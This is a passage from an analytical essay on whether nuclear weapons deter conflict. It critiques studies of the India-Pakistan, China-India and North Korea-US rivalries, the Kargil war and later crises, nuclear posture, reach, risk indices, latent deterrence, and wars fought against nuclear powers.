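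*H* + *F* / (*H* + 1)

Here *H* is the state's hostility level and *F* is its fatality category, from 0 for no deaths to 6 for 1,000 or more. The pair's score is the sum of the two states' scores minus 2, and a year without a dispute scores 0. If both states use force and each loses between 1 and 25 soldiers, the pair scores 2.67. A war that kills at least 1,000 on each side scores 7. (Bailo and Goldsmith give the range as 0 to 6, but their formula and results both reach 7.) They then averaged each year's score with the scores from the previous four years.

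For each rivalry they then chose 17 to 27 possible donors, which are other pairs of states with a similar history of conflict before both rivals had nuclear weapons. They left out pairs of nuclear states and any pair that included one of the rivals. The donors are only loosely similar to the rivals, because about 99.5 per cent of all dyad-years score zero and the donor pools include every eligible pair within 11 to 15 standard deviations of the rivals' own average.

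The software calculates a weight for each donor, using the weights *W* that minimize ‖*X*₁ − *X*₀*W*‖. Here *X*₁ describes the rivals before the second one got the bomb, and *X*₀ describes the donors. Both cover 21 characteristics, including military strength, trade, alliances, type of government, the distance between capitals and the number of years since the last dispute. The software also sets how much each characteristic counts, based on how well it helps reproduce the rivals' past conflict.

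The stand-in for India and Pakistan is a weighted average of Egypt–Israel (0.565), Greece–Turkey (0.324), Nicaragua–Costa Rica (0.106) and Chile–Argentina (0.005). In an invented example, if those pairs scored 2, 1, 0 and 0 in one year, the stand-in would score about 1.45. If India and Pakistan scored 3.5 that year, the method would attribute the difference of about 2 to the fact that both have nuclear weapons.

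### One rise in three

| | India–Pakistan | China–India | North Korea–United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both nuclear from | 1990 | 1988 | 2006 |
| Main donors | Egypt–Israel 0.565, Greece–Turkey 0.324, Nicaragua–Costa Rica 0.106 | Nicaragua–Costa Rica 0.531, Greece–Turkey 0.347, Honduras–El Salvador 0.122 | Israel–Saudi Arabia 0.354, Greece–Turkey 0.285, Turkey–Yugoslavia 0.177, China–Thailand 0.174 |
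| Typical error of the stand-in before that date | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.20 |
| Standard deviation of the rivals' yearly scores before that date | 1.75 | 1.68 | 1.89 |
| Conflict afterwards | Well above the stand-in | About the same | Below the stand-in |

Only India and Pakistan behaved as the paradox predicts. Bailo and Goldsmith also tested a narrower version, based on Powell's model, in which the paradox applies when one side is much weaker but cares more about the quarrel. They judge that both Pakistan and North Korea fit this description, but conflict rose only in Pakistan's case. They conclude that the paradox has little systematic support and warn that scholars probably chose to study India and Pakistan because the two seemed to fit it.

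The stand-ins fit the past less well than they appear to in the table. The errors are for five-year averages, but the standard deviations are for single years, which vary more. If the yearly scores were unrelated, averaging would cut the standard deviations to about 0.78, 0.75 and 0.84. The scores are surely related, so the right figures are probably somewhat higher. Even so, for China–India and North Korea–United States, the stand-in may have fit hardly better than a flat line at the rivals' own average.

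The North Korean result is the weakest because it covers only 2007 to 2010. Each year is averaged with the four before it, so even the 2010 figure includes 2006, the year of the first test. The data end before four of North Korea's six tests. In 2010 a torpedo, almost certainly North Korean, sank the South Korean warship *Cheonan* and killed 46 sailors, but this adds only 2 to that year's score for North Korea and the United States because the dead were South Korean. Bailo and Goldsmith got similar results from yearly scores, and note that the following decade brought missile launches and angry words but nothing like North Korea's attacks on American forces in the 1960s.

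China and India settled much of a tense border stand-off in 1988, when Indian prime minister Rajiv Gandhi visited Beijing. Bailo and Goldsmith count both countries as nuclear from that same year, so better relations could have hidden an emboldening effect of the weapons. Conflict then stayed near zero for both the real pair and the stand-in, so the weapons could hardly have reduced it further. In 2020, ten years after the data end, Chinese and Indian troops fought hand to hand in the Galwan valley, and at least 24 of them died.

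An insurgency against Indian rule broke out in Kashmir in 1989, and Pakistan supported it. Bailo and Goldsmith start the nuclear period for India and Pakistan a year later, so synthetic control can't separate the effect of nuclear weapons on disputes from the effect of the insurgency. Kapur would say that the bomb emboldened Pakistan to support the insurgents, but many Kashmiris were angry about a 1987 state election that they thought India had rigged, and they would have been angry even if Pakistan had no bomb.

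The main donor, Egypt and Israel, is also a questionable comparison for India and Pakistan in the 1990s. Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in 1979, so more than half of the stand-in comes from a pair that had already settled its dispute. India and Pakistan had not settled theirs, and might have had a violent decade with or without nuclear weapons. Israel also had nuclear weapons for most of the period, so the estimate is for a rivalry in which at most one side has them, not one in which neither does.

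Chance is also hard to rule out. Analysts often test a synthetic control by pretending that each donor received the treatment and checking whether the real case diverges more than all of them. With 17 to 27 donors, a case that passes this test still has a *p* of about 4 to 6 per cent.

### Fewer disputes but more conflict

In James Fearon's comparison on Good Authority, India and Pakistan each had fewer disputes per year after acquiring nuclear weapons. That seems to contradict Bailo and Goldsmith's finding. Their stand-in can't explain the difference, because its level of conflict barely changed between the 1980s and the 1990s. Conflict between India and Pakistan must therefore have risen compared with their own recent past, as well as compared with the stand-in.

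The findings differ largely because Fearon counts disputes, while Bailo and Goldsmith score how serious each year was. Suppose two rivals have two brief disputes a year in which nobody dies, then begin shelling each other continuously, each losing between 26 and 100 soldiers a year. Under the six-month rule, the shelling counts as one dispute however many years it lasts, so the number of disputes falls. But the yearly score rises from 2 to 3.33, which was also the median for India and Pakistan from 1990 to 2010.

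Fearon's totals for India and Pakistan also count disputes with other countries. India's early disputes include those with Portugal over Goa and with China over the Himalayan border, and Pakistan had disputes with Afghanistan. A fall in these disputes could lower each country's total even if India and Pakistan fought each other more.

The results also depend on the dates used. Counting India as nuclear from its 1974 test includes the fairly quiet years after the 1971 war, while counting Pakistan as nuclear only from its 1998 tests puts most of the violent 1990s before the bomb. Fearon's data also stop in 2001, nine years before Bailo and Goldsmith's. Both findings can therefore be right, but neither supports a simple claim that the bomb made the two countries more or less peaceful.

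Bailo and Goldsmith's averaging also gives steady violence a higher score than a short war. A war that scores 7 after four quiet years averages 1.4 over the five years, while a year that scores 5.92 after four years at 3.33 averages 3.85. This helps explain why 1999 comes out worse than 1965 or 1971, although both earlier wars killed far more people. They say that all three wars fall in the top fatality category, but India and Pakistan's highest yearly score as nuclear powers, presumably for 1999, is 5.92. The formula gives that score if each side lost between 501 and 999 soldiers and only one was coded as at war.

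### The Kargil war

Early in 1999, Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, the de facto border in Kashmir, and occupied heights above the road that supplies Indian forces in Ladakh. *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (Sood, 2026) recounts what followed from the viewpoint of a former Indian diplomat. Pakistan claimed that the intruders were Kashmiri militants, but India intercepted telephone calls between Pakistani generals that revealed the army's role. Indian troops attacked uphill, supported by the air force, which had orders not to cross the line. In July, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif flew to Washington for help, and President Clinton told him to withdraw. The fighting ended on 26 July with the line unchanged.

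Scholars disagree about whether nuclear weapons encouraged Pakistan to attack and whether they restrained India. In *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, Kapur (2005) says they did encourage Pakistan, but that the usual paradox, which attributes this to a low risk of nuclear war, gets the reason backwards. If the risk were low, India could safely retaliate with its full strength, and Pakistan, as the weaker side, wouldn't dare attack. As his shield argument implies, the danger of nuclear war protects Pakistan. In *Ten Years of Instability in a Nuclear South Asia* (2008), he adds that this danger draws the foreign attention to Kashmir that Pakistan wants.

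Kapur, however, explains India's restraint in 1999 by citing V. P. Malik, the Indian army chief, who said that political leaders wanted to win international support (quoted in Bailo and Goldsmith). This explanation fits awkwardly with the shield argument, because it suggests that India would have held back even if Pakistan had no bomb. Kapur can reply that his argument only requires Pakistan to have expected a shield when it attacked, whether or not the shield worked.

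Ganguly (2008), in *Nuclear Stability in South Asia*, thinks Pakistan's nuclear weapons did restrain India and kept the war small. He doubts that India held back out of concern for its image, because its government had defied world opinion a year earlier by testing its own weapons, and it faced an angry public and an approaching election. According to Bailo and Goldsmith, he concedes that he has no incontrovertible public statement to prove that Pakistan's weapons were the reason. Because he argues by elimination, his case fails if India had some other reason to stay on its side of the line.

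War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* supplies one. Its author, Negeen Pegahi, argues that India wanted only to remove the intruders, and that attacking elsewhere wouldn't have helped. India did open a second front in 1965, but the threat was much larger then. About 30,000 Pakistanis had crossed the line and might have cut off the whole Kashmir valley, compared with about 1,500 in the far north in 1999. Pegahi puts the deaths at about 7,000 in 1965 and 700 in 1999. (Bailo and Goldsmith's sources give a higher figure for Kargil.)

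Pegahi also denies that the bomb encouraged Pakistan. Four generals planned the operation, and the researchers with the best access to them report that the generals hardly thought about nuclear weapons. They expected India to find every response unattractive. Pakistani troops would be hard to dislodge, the monsoon was coming, and Indian forces elsewhere in Kashmir were tied down fighting insurgents. Further south, India's army was larger than Pakistan's, but not by enough to promise a successful offensive.

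Pervez Musharraf had proposed such an operation for years, and his superiors had rejected it as too risky. In October 1998 he became army chief, under a prime minister who paid little attention to the details. Kapur could answer that Pakistan's nuclear tests in May 1998 made the old plan look less dangerous. The tests and Musharraf's promotion came within six months of each other, so we can't tell from the date of the attack which one mattered.

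Pakistan had nuclear capability before the tests. Michael Krepon, an analyst at the Stimson Center in Washington, notes that Kargil came perhaps ten years after India and Pakistan had covertly acquired it. The long delay before Pakistan's generals sent their own troops suggests that possession alone may not have been enough to embolden them, though they backed the insurgents in the meantime.

Pegahi has better evidence than Kapur about why Pakistan attacked, because it concerns what the generals who planned the attack thought about, while Kapur has to infer the bomb's influence from what Pakistan did. The generals seem to have attacked a nuclear-armed neighbour without giving the danger much thought, which is also a problem for Waltz, who expected nuclear weapons to make a new nuclear state careful. The evidence is too thin to say whether India showed restraint because of world opinion, fear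 of escalation or a limited aim, and Indian leaders may well have had all three in mind.

### From mobilization to air strikes

Later crises began with attacks by militants whom India accused Pakistan of supporting. The casualty figures are Sood's.

| Crisis | Attack in India | Military response | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–02 | Gunmen attack parliament in December 2001. Militants kill 34 people at an army camp in May 2002 | Both countries mobilize, with nearly a million troops between them. Artillery duels, but no Indian invasion | In June, Musharraf promises the United States that he will stop infiltration into Indian Kashmir |
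| 2008 | Ten gunmen attack Mumbai for three days, with 174 deaths | None | Pakistan detains leaders of Lashkar-e-Taiba, the group responsible |
| 2016 | Militants kill 19 soldiers at Uri | Five Indian teams cross the Line of Control by night to hit militants' staging posts | Pakistan denies that the raid took place |
| 2019 | A bomber kills 46 paramilitary troops in Pulwama | Indian aircraft bomb a site at Balakot, which India calls a militant training camp. Pakistani aircraft enter Indian Kashmir the next day | Pakistan returns a captured Indian pilot after American pressure |
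| 2025 | Gunmen kill 26 civilians near Pahalgam | Four days of missile, drone and artillery attacks | Ceasefire on 10 May |

In 2002, fear of escalation probably restrained India. Brajesh Mishra, then the national security adviser, later said he was fairly certain that Pakistan would threaten nuclear use if Indian troops crossed the border. But India's reserve formations also took more than a month to reach the front, and Pakistan's forces, which had less distance to cover, were in place sooner. By then a quick, limited attack was no longer possible. Some of the officials Sood spoke to about 2008 said Pakistan's willingness to use nuclear weapons first had deterred India, while others said India couldn't hit the militants' leaders precisely enough.

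Events after the 2002 crisis partly support Michael Cohen's view that a frightening crisis teaches leaders to be careful. Infiltration and firing across the line had fallen by 90 per cent by late June, and in November 2003 the two armies began a ceasefire that lasted five years. Musharraf was in charge at Kargil and throughout this calmer period, so a change of leader can't explain the difference. American pressure might explain it, because the United States needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan and had a strong interest in keeping the border quiet.

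Since 2016 India has answered major attacks with force, reaching further into Pakistan each time. The 2016 raids stayed inside Kashmir, while the strike on Balakot hit Pakistan proper. On 7 May 2025, India struck nine sites in 25 minutes, including the headquarters of Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. India claimed to have killed a hundred terrorists. Pakistan said the strikes had killed 31 civilians, and that it had shot down five Indian aircraft, which India denied.

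India told Pakistan that it had finished its strikes, but both sides kept up drone and missile attacks for three more nights. Pakistan claimed to have hit 26 targets, and India admitted limited damage at four air force stations. On the morning of 10 May, India struck nine military airfields and three air defence units. The ceasefire began that afternoon. President Trump announced it as the result of American mediation, while India insisted that the two countries had arranged it themselves.

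There was less talk of nuclear weapons in the 2025 crisis between India and Pakistan than in the smaller one of 2019, when Pakistan publicized a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear arsenal. Reports of another such meeting alarmed US officials on 9 May 2025, but Pakistan's defence minister said no meeting had taken place. Apart from this episode, according to Sood, neither government made a nuclear threat.

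Since 2016, India has become more willing to retaliate as Pakistan's arsenal has grown, which counts against the simplest shield argument. This better fits another of Kapur's warnings, made in 2008, that repeated crises would push India towards a more aggressive military posture and so make further conflict more likely.

India and Pakistan have not fought a large war since their 1998 nuclear tests, which fits Ganguly's claim that the weapons prevent full-scale war, but that claim is hard to test. The two countries fought three large wars in the 51 years before the tests. At that rate, we would expect about 1.6 in the following 28 years, with a 19 per cent chance of none. If we date the nuclear period from 1990 instead, the chance of none falls to about 8 per cent. The absence of a large war is encouraging, but it could easily be luck.

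Park (2026), in *Nuclear Opportunism and the Strategic Ceiling*, attributes both the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025 and its end to nuclear weapons. In Park's account, the two countries felt safe enough to use force because neither expected a full-scale invasion, then accepted mediation because they were anxious about nuclear war. Each claim is plausible, but if more fighting and less fighting both count as evidence for the theory, it must also predict when governments will feel safe and when they will feel anxious.

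### Conflict through others

Dispute data record these crises poorly because they count only actions that states take openly. A massacre by militants doesn't count as the start of a dispute between governments, even if one government secretly helped, but an air strike in response does. If no dispute was already under way, a future edition of the data would list India as the initiator in May 2025. A count of initiations would then suggest that a nuclear state had become more aggressive, while leaving out the attack India said it was retaliating for.

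Atwell and Logan set out to correct this kind of omission by recording both how intense a conflict was and whether it was direct. They found more indirect conflict between nuclear powers. *The Wars Nuclear Weapons Don't Prevent*, the Irregular Warfare Initiative's introduction to a podcast interview with them, lists the main forms of indirect conflict as proxy warfare, training and equipping other countries' forces, covert action and cyber operations.

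Leaving out indirect clashes can reverse a conclusion. If two rivals had eight direct clashes and two indirect ones in the ten years before both had nuclear weapons, then four direct and eight indirect in the ten years after, the total would have risen from ten to twelve. Counting only direct clashes would show a fall by half, which would look like successful deterrence. That fall would still be real and valuable, since direct clashes are the most likely to lead to nuclear war.

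In South Asia, indirect conflict has also led to direct conflict instead of replacing it. Every clash in the table since 2016 began as retaliation for a militant attack. Pakistan used irregular fighters long before it had nuclear weapons, sending tribesmen into Kashmir in 1947 and infiltrators in 1965. Nuclear weapons therefore can't have started the practice, though they may have given Pakistan another reason to continue it.

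Bailo and Goldsmith's finding of no change for China and India also covers only direct conflict. According to Sood, early assessments of the May 2025 fighting suggest that China gave Pakistan real-time information for warning and targeting. Chinese and Indian forces didn't clash, so a count of direct disputes would include none between China and India for that episode, while a measure like Atwell and Logan's might treat it as indirect conflict between two nuclear powers.

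Indirect conflict is harder to measure than open clashes because governments try to hide it. In July 2008, a car bomb at the Indian embassy in Kabul killed 58 people. Sood writes that Pakistani intelligence had coordinated the attack with the Haqqani network, an Afghan militant group. A researcher has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to record the bombing as Pakistani action against India. Intelligence agencies and journalists also watch nuclear powers more closely than most other states, so any difference between nuclear pairs and other pairs may come partly from how often indirect conflict is discovered.

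## Whether possession alone deters

Most of the studies described so far record only whether a state has nuclear weapons. They therefore put South Africa, which had at most a few bombs in the mid-1980s, in the same category as the United States, which had more than 20,000. This coding makes sense if any usable weapon is enough to deter attack, regardless of the arsenal's size or its owner's plans for using it. This idea, called capability-threshold deterrence, has had serious defenders, but states without nuclear weapons have often attacked states that have them.

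### How few weapons might be enough

McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in 1969 that it would be a catastrophic blunder for a country's leaders to make any decision likely to bring even one hydrogen bomb down on one of their own cities. In 1983 he described "existential deterrence", the caution that comes from the weapons' existence and uncertainty about what would happen in a war, rather than from what a government says about how it would use them. He had in mind two superpowers with huge arsenals that would partly survive any attack. Waltz applied much the same reasoning to small forces such as China's.

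The arithmetic supports Waltz if each weapon has an independent chance of surviving a first strike. The table shows the chance that at least one survives.

| Weapons | If the attacker destroys each with 90% probability | If it destroys each with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 2% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 39% |

Suppose an attacker would gain 300 by disarming its rival and lose 10,000 if a surviving weapon hit one of its cities. It would be deterred if the chance of a hit were above 3 per cent. If the attacker expected to destroy 99 of every 100 weapons, and any survivor would hit a city, the chance of a hit would be about 5 per cent against a rival with five weapons, which is enough to deter it, but only about 2 per cent against a rival with two.

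Each weapon's chance of surviving a first strike may not be independent of the others'. If they are all in one bunker, or a spy supplies a complete list of hiding places, the attacker probably destroys all of them or none, so having fifty weapons instead of five barely improves the odds that one survives. To retaliate, the state also needs someone with the authority to launch a surviving weapon to be alive, and the weapon has to get through air defences.

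The calculation also covers only an attack meant to disarm or destroy the state, which would then have little reason to hold back. Waltz himself didn't expect nuclear weapons to deter attacks over minor stakes.

Research on larger arsenals gives Bundy some support. Matthew Kroenig finds that states with more nuclear weapons than their opponents tend to win crises, but recoding a few disputed cases weakens his result. A secure second-strike capability also predicts victory more consistently than a numerical lead does. Suh found no evidence that a superpower's nuclear advantage reduced the number of disputes targeting its allies during the Cold War. More weapons may well add little beyond some point, but on this evidence that point is a secure second-strike force, well beyond the first bomb.

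### Posture

Narang (2013), in *What Does it Take to Deter?*, criticizes earlier scholars for an "existential bias", the assumption that merely possessing nuclear weapons deters armed conflict. He compares regional nuclear powers by posture, which covers the weapons a state deploys, its plans for using them and who controls them.

| Posture | What the state threatens | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Catalytic | To reveal or prepare its weapons, so that a powerful friend steps in | South Africa; Pakistan until 1998 |
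| Assured retaliation | To answer a nuclear attack with a nuclear attack | India, China |
| Asymmetric escalation | To use nuclear weapons first if a conventional attack goes too far | France; Pakistan since 1998 |

Narang finds that the three postures differ in how well they deter conventional attack. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on his later book, he writes that asymmetric escalation "seems to work". He calls the implication disturbing because more states may adopt this posture, even though it makes accidental nuclear use more likely.

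An average across all nuclear states would hide such a difference. Suppose non-nuclear states and nuclear states with either of the first two postures face 4 attacks per 100 years, while nuclear states with asymmetric escalation face 1. If the three postures are equally common, nuclear states average 3. An analyst who records only possession would conclude that nuclear weapons prevent a quarter of attacks, when they prevent three quarters under asymmetric escalation and none under the other two postures.

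Narang's book compares too few states to demolish the assumption that possession provides deterrence, although Shaw, in *Posture Matters, but Stability Matters More*, thinks it does. The only two examples of asymmetric escalation are France and Pakistan, and France had such friendly neighbours that it would have faced few attacks under any posture.

The evidence depends heavily on Pakistan. In *Posturing for Peace?*, Narang (2010) treats Pakistan's change of posture in 1998 as a test because India kept to assured retaliation throughout. But both countries also tested nuclear weapons that year, and Musharraf took over Pakistan's army a few months later, so the effect of the change in posture is hard to isolate.

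India's air strike in 2019 and its missile strikes in 2025 also show that Pakistan's threat of first use doesn't prevent limited attacks. Nur Khan, an airfield India hit in 2025, is close to the headquarters of the organization that guards Pakistan's nuclear weapons. However, India has not sent its army across the international border, which is the attack Pakistan most wants to deter.

### Reach

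A state also needs a way to deliver its weapons to the opponent. In *Achieving Minimum Deterrence*, Suh objects that statistical studies treat every nuclear state as able to destroy every opponent. His dataset instead records, for each pair of states, whether one could carry out a nuclear strike on the other, given its deployed delivery systems, their range and the distance between the two countries. A pair's status can therefore change when one side deploys a longer-range missile, even if that side has had nuclear weapons for decades. Some published findings depend on whether the analyst measures possession or reach.

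The distinction matters for several cases already discussed. Bailo and Goldsmith count the United States and Pakistan as a pair of nuclear states, but in the years they cover, Pakistan had no missile that could reach the United States. They start the nuclear period for North Korea and the United States in 2006, eleven years before North Korea first tested a missile with intercontinental range. South Africa's Buccaneer bombers could reach Angola, but not Cuba or the Soviet Union, whose intervention the South African government feared most.

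Distance between countries is an imperfect measure of reach too. North Korea had shorter-range missiles that could hit American bases in South Korea and Japan long before it had any that could reach California, and an American president would have to take the threat to those bases into account.

### Deterring by losing control

Sanaei (2021), in *A Double-Edged Sword*, builds on Schelling's point about threats that leave something to chance. He argues that the deterrent in small disputes is the chance that the weapons will go off without the leaders' permission, which he calls nuclear risk.

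An alert makes mistakes of this kind more likely. On 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Soviet intervention in Hungary, American commanders received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria and a British aircraft shot down there. The jets over Turkey were a flock of geese, the fighters were a few aircraft escorting Syria's president home from Moscow, and the British aircraft had a mechanical fault. People assumed the worst about each report because they already expected trouble.

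Sanaei scores each nuclear state's risk from 0 to 5, with one point for each of the following:

- a history of volatile relations between civilian leaders and the military
- no regular turnover of governments
- poor warning systems, such as radars and satellites
- no backup communications to preserve the chain of command after an attack
- threats that would require a very fast response

For 2000, Pakistan scores 5 and India 2. The United States, Russia, China and Israel score 1 each, and Britain and France score 0.

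Sanaei tested the index on disputes after the Second World War, using data on whether each state in a pair challenged the other in a given year. States with riskier arsenals were targeted in fewer disputes. But when challenged, they were less likely to respond with force, presumably because their leaders feared what their own weapons might do. Both results were statistically significant in all four versions of the analysis. Depending on its index score, a nuclear state could be more or less likely than a non-nuclear one to be targeted. If that is right, possession alone doesn't guarantee fewer challenges.

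Sanaei admits that the index is subjective, and Pakistan's score is far above any other country's in his example year. A second analysis estimates the risk statistically, but it assumes that one of his two hypotheses is true and then tests the other, so it provides only limited confirmation.

His model is also less favourable to deterrence than he thinks. A non-nuclear challenger makes a threat, and the nuclear state either gives in or resists. If it resists, the challenger backs down or fights, and a fight turns nuclear with probability *ρ*, which only the nuclear state knows. A nuclear state that expects a fight gives in if

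*ρ* > (*v* + *w*) / (*C* + *w*)

where *v* is the value of the prize, *w* is the state's payoff from a conventional war, and *C* is its loss in a nuclear war. With *v* = 10, *w* = −2 and *C* = 1,000, it gives in if the risk is above 0.8 per cent. Suppose the challenger would gain 2 from a conventional war, lose 3 by backing down and lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. It then backs down if it thinks the risk is above 0.5 per cent.

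Suppose the challenger knows only that the risk is between 0 and 2 per cent, with an average of 1 per cent. If it expects every nuclear state to resist, it is deterred from making a threat because it would have to back down.

In a second possible outcome, states with a risk above 0.8 per cent give in. Any state that resists must then have a lower risk, averaging about 0.4 per cent, and the challenger is willing to fight it. The challenger has a 60 per cent chance of getting the prize without a fight, and gains about 5 on average by making a threat. If the risk could be no higher than 1 per cent, only a fifth of nuclear states would give in, and the average gain would be about 0.4. In this outcome, a more dangerous arsenal makes a challenge more attractive, because its owner is more afraid of it and so more likely to give in.

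Sanaei concludes in his appendix that greater risk deters the challenger here as well, but the probabilities in his formula add up to more than 1, and correcting them reverses the result. His statistical finding may still be right, but it needs another explanation of why the owner's fear doesn't encourage its rivals.

### Deterring without a bomb

Possessing nuclear weapons may not always be sufficient for deterrence, and it may not be necessary either. In 1977, Yugoslav General Ivan Kukoč warned that his country would build nuclear weapons if attacked. Yugoslavia had reactors and a small plant for separating plutonium, which gave it some nuclear latency, meaning the ability to build a bomb fairly soon.

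Fuhrmann's *Influence without Arms* (2024) examines whether such threats work. Its opening chapter, *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, describes three ways in which latency could deter an attack:

- **Proliferation.** The state threatens to build the bomb if someone attacks it. This is fairly easy to believe, but the attacker suffers no immediate damage.
- **Delayed attack.** The state threatens to build a bomb during the war and use it. Japan could probably build one within a year, according to an American intelligence estimate from 1999.
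- **Doubt.** The attacker isn't sure whether the state already has a bomb.

The threat to build a bomb also deters only if the attacker believes that the state will not build one unless it is attacked, because a rival that expects the bomb anyway has nothing to gain by waiting.

Iraq tried to exploit its nuclear latency after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Saddam Hussein ordered a crash programme to produce a weapon by April 1991. The American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, worried that Iraq might already have one. The coalition attacked anyway and won by the end of February, before Iraq's target date. A threat to retaliate later is of little use to a state that may lose the war first.

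Statistical studies disagree about whether nuclear latency, the ability to build nuclear weapons, deters disputes. In *Almost nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) counted a country as latent if it had at least one plant for enriching uranium or separating plutonium, and identified 31 such countries between 1939 and 2012. In a preliminary test, latent states were less likely to be targets of disputes. In *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, Mehta and Whitlark (2017) used a different research design and examined a wider range of military and bargaining outcomes. They concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence", and found that it makes American sanctions more likely.

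Part of the disagreement may come from how much latent states differ. Japan, Germany and the Netherlands are rich countries with a powerful ally, so few governments would attack them whether or not they could enrich uranium. Iraq and Iran faced hostile neighbours and a superpower determined to keep them from getting the bomb. Studies can easily find opposite average effects depending on how they handle these differences, and neither average would describe both groups.

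Fuhrmann has suggested conditions that could reconcile the results. He argues that latency deters when the potential attacker opposes the state getting the bomb, doubts that an attack would make this less likely, and has less at stake in the dispute. Strong opposition can backfire if the rival thinks bombing will delay the weapon, because it then has the best reason to attack.

In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, Fuhrmann (2026) returns to his argument of a year earlier that countries don't always have to build nuclear weapons to benefit from nuclear deterrence. Iran is a serious counterexample, at least for states whose rivals can find and reach their nuclear plants. Israel and the United States could do both in June 2025, when Iran's capacity to build nuclear weapons made it a target.

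### Attacks by non-nuclear states

The most direct evidence against the idea that possession alone deters comes from wars in which only one side had nuclear weapons. Bernard Brodie, an early theorist of nuclear strategy, expected that a state without atomic bombs would accept war against a state that had them only if it was attacked directly. Avey counts sixteen wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states from 1945 to 2010, and nineteen between non-nuclear states.

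These totals make asymmetric wars look rarer than they are. In Bailo and Goldsmith's data, which cover most of the same period, pairs with no nuclear state have about ten times as many dyad-years as pairs with one. Wars were therefore roughly eight times as frequent per dyad-year in the asymmetric pairs. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that no state dares to fight a nuclear power. It doesn't show that nuclear weapons cause wars, because the nuclear powers include the states most able to fight far from home.

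Avey's figures leave out some wars that would inflate the non-nuclear total. According to the appendix to his book, *Counting Wars in Nuclear Monopoly*, he excludes most fighting between non-nuclear members of American-led coalitions and their opponents, because many of those members would have stayed out without the United States. Another list of wars counts the Soviet Union as a participant in Korea and therefore drops that war from the asymmetric group.

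Avey argues that a government that risks fighting a nuclear power tries to keep that power's benefit from a nuclear strike smaller than the drawbacks. A strike could destroy the territory in dispute, harm friendly or neutral countries, bring new opponents into the war, and encourage other states to build the bomb. A nuclear power that can win with conventional forces has no reason to accept these drawbacks. In the table, which uses invented numbers, the drawbacks total 100.

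| Non-nuclear opponent | What is at stake for the nuclear power | Value | Its chance of success without and with nuclear use | Benefit of nuclear use | Worth using? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Disputed land | 100 | 99%, 100% | 1 | No |
| Weak | Its own survival | 5,000 | 99%, 100% | 50 | No |
| Strong | Disputed land | 100 | 50%, 90% | 40 | No |
| Strong | Its own survival | 5,000 | 50%, 90% | 2,000 | Yes |

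A strong non-nuclear state therefore has to limit its aims, as Avey thinks Stalin did in Berlin, while a weak one has more freedom because it poses little danger. So Avey predicts that wars will mostly occur when the nuclear power is also much stronger conventionally, and his data fit this prediction.

One alternative explanation is that strong non-nuclear states get what they want without a war. The appendix offers little evidence for this. About 90 per cent of disputes ended in a draw. In disputes that didn't become wars, nuclear states won 41 times and non-nuclear states 20 times. The non-nuclear winners were typically at an eight-to-one disadvantage in military spending per soldier, compared with four to one for the non-nuclear losers. These ratios are rough because there were so few victories and the coding of who won is so uncertain, but they don't suggest that strong non-nuclear states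 were winning without a war.

Another explanation is the "nuclear taboo", a norm against using nuclear weapons that would let non-nuclear leaders ignore those weapons. Avey replies that many of these leaders thought carefully about the possibility of a nuclear strike, and that a taboo should protect strong and weak opponents equally. He accepts that leaders can make use of the norm, for example by counting on international outrage to make a strike less attractive.

 

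Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, about six years after Israel had assembled its first nuclear device. Egypt had reason to believe that Israel cared about the Sinai peninsula, because Israel had fought to take it in 1967 and to hold it in 1969 and 1970. Egypt was also unusually vulnerable to nuclear attack. An American report had warned in 1964 that one well-placed nuclear device could burst the Aswan High Dam and send a wall of water down the Nile valley, where almost all Egyptians live.

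Both countries mainly attacked land that Israel had occupied in 1967. Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal and at first stopped within about fifteen kilometres of it. Avey would expect a government to fight this way if it feared a nuclear response. But Egypt also had a sound conventional reason to stop there, because its anti-aircraft missiles covered only a strip beside the canal. When its army advanced further on 14 October, it suffered heavy losses. We therefore can't tell from the limited advance how much Israel's nuclear weapons mattered.

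Ukraine has gone further than Egypt did. In August 2024 its army invaded Russia's Kursk region and held territory there for months. It has also struck refineries, ammunition depots and airfields deep inside Russia with drones and missiles. In November 2024, Vladimir Putin broadened the conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons, but the attacks continued. On 1 June 2025, Ukrainian drones hidden in trucks struck bomber bases as far away as Siberia, hitting aircraft that included some long-range bombers from Russia's nuclear forces. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated about half as many.

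These attacks are hard to reconcile with Avey's theory, which predicts that a nuclear power won't face major threats to its territory or critical military assets in such wars. He could answer that none of them came close to a major threat. Ukraine occupied a small part of one border region, and Russia's missiles and submarines could still destroy any country. Ukraine was also fighting an invader for its survival, so Russia had already done much of the harm it might otherwise have threatened.

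Iran attacked Israel directly for the first time in April 2024, with more than 300 drones and missiles, after an Israeli strike killed Iranian officers in Damascus. It fired about 180 ballistic missiles at Israel in October 2024. In the war of June 2025 it fired more than 500, which killed about thirty people. Israel's nuclear weapons prevented none of these attacks. All of them followed Israeli attacks on Iran or its allies, and Iran had no army within reach of Israel. A nuclear response would have done Israel great harm, and its aircraft and missile defences could handle most of the danger.

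### Which attacks possession prevents

Nobody has tried to conquer a nuclear-armed state or overthrow its government by invasion. But the Soviet Union and the United States have both invaded non-nuclear states and removed their governments, the Soviet Union in Hungary and Czechoslovakia and the United States in Panama, Afghanistan and Iraq. This contrast suggests that nuclear weapons deter conquest, but it exaggerates their effect, since the United States, the Soviet Union and China were very hard to conquer anyway. Pakistan is a more useful case because it lost its eastern half in a war with India in 1971, and India has attempted nothing comparable since Pakistan acquired the bomb.

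Nobody has used nuclear weapons against any state since 1945, whether or not it had its own, so the absence of nuclear attacks on nuclear powers is weaker evidence of deterrence than it seems.

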